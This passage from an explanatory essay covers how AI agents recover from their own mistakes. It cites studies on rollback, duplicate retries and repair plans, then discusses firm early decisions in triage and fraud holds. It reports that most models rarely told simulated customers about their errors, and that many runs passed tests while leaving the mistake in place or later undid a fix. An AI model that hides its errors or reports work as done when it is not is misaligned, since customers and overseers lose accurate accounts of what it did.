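
Zhai and colleagues tested a more selective method for users who change their instructions partway through a task. The agent goes back to just before the earliest step that conflicts with the new instruction and can't be exactly undone. Across 144 runs per method with simulated tools, this method's results scored 3.07 out of 5, compared with 3.17 for starting again. It discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for a restart, but used more tokens. Agents that knew the final instruction from the beginning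 scored 3.79, which suggests that neither method fully makes up for starting with the wrong instruction.

For a customer relationship, the company should trace which later steps depended on the label rather than roll everything back to an earlier date. The label came first, so rolling back to just before it would discard eleven months of work, most of it unrelated. *SagaLLM* records each step's inputs and outputs and keeps a graph of the dependencies between steps, so it can compensate for a step long after it happened.

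A repair can also cause new harm. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested cases where an action such as a payment went through but the confirmation was lost. Retrying produced duplicate effects in 53% of trials. Adding a unique key to each request, which lets the receiving system ignore repeats, eliminated duplicates on the three tasks where that system supported keys. Most tasks lacked that support, so the overall rate fell only to 45%. The models were small, but anyone who sends a second refund because the first one seemed to fail runs the same risk.

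The most direct evidence comes from *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026). It collected 129 mistakes that agents had made on their own, restored the situation just after each one, and had up to 12 models continue from there. A full recovery meant fixing the mistake, protecting other data, finishing the task and, if there was a simulated customer, telling them about the mistake.

| Help the model received | Mistakes corrected, all models | Full recoveries, all models | Full recoveries, GPT-6.1 Sol |
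|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| A notice that an earlier action was wrong | 2% | 2% | 15% |
| The location of the mistake | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| A repair plan | 11% | 5% | 27% |

These rates are low partly because 15 of the mistakes were impossible to fix and another 57 had no known fix. On customer-service and scripted tasks with a proven fix, the best model fully recovered 54% of the time with a plan. Even so, an agent probably needs to know what a wrong customer label changed and how to reverse each change, not just that the label was wrong.

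The company should also check the result itself, and again later. In one group of tasks, 40 of 84 runs that passed the task's test left the original mistake in place, including a duplicate payment. In another group, 13 of the 84 runs that corrected a mistake with a plan later undid the correction.

Agents can't be trusted to tell the customer about the mistake either. Without a plan, GPT-6.1 Sol mentioned it in 74% of telecom and banking runs, but no other model did so in more than 6%. When given the location of the mistake, GPT-6.1 Sol usually fixed it first and explained afterwards. That seems reasonable when the fix only restores what the customer should have had. If the fix would change something the customer now relies on, the agent should ask first.

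### When a firm early decision is better

Normal service is a safe default for the software company because everyone can have it while the company waits for better evidence, but an emergency department can't treat everyone first. If a nurse spends ten extra minutes questioning each arrival, the sickest patients may deteriorate in the queue. The nurse should decide quickly who goes first, and other staff should act on that decision without reconsidering it.

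Even there, a firm decision about urgency can leave the diagnosis open. Staff can reassess patients who are still waiting, and a physician can still test for a clot when a note mentions heart failure.

A firm early decision also makes sense when acting would do little harm and waiting could do a lot. Suppose a bank loses 100 if a fraudulent payment goes through and 5 if it wrongly delays an honest one. It should hold the payment whenever the probability of fraud is above 5/105, or about 5%. The bank can act on much weaker evidence than the single message from the software customer, because it can release the payment as soon as the account holder confirms it.
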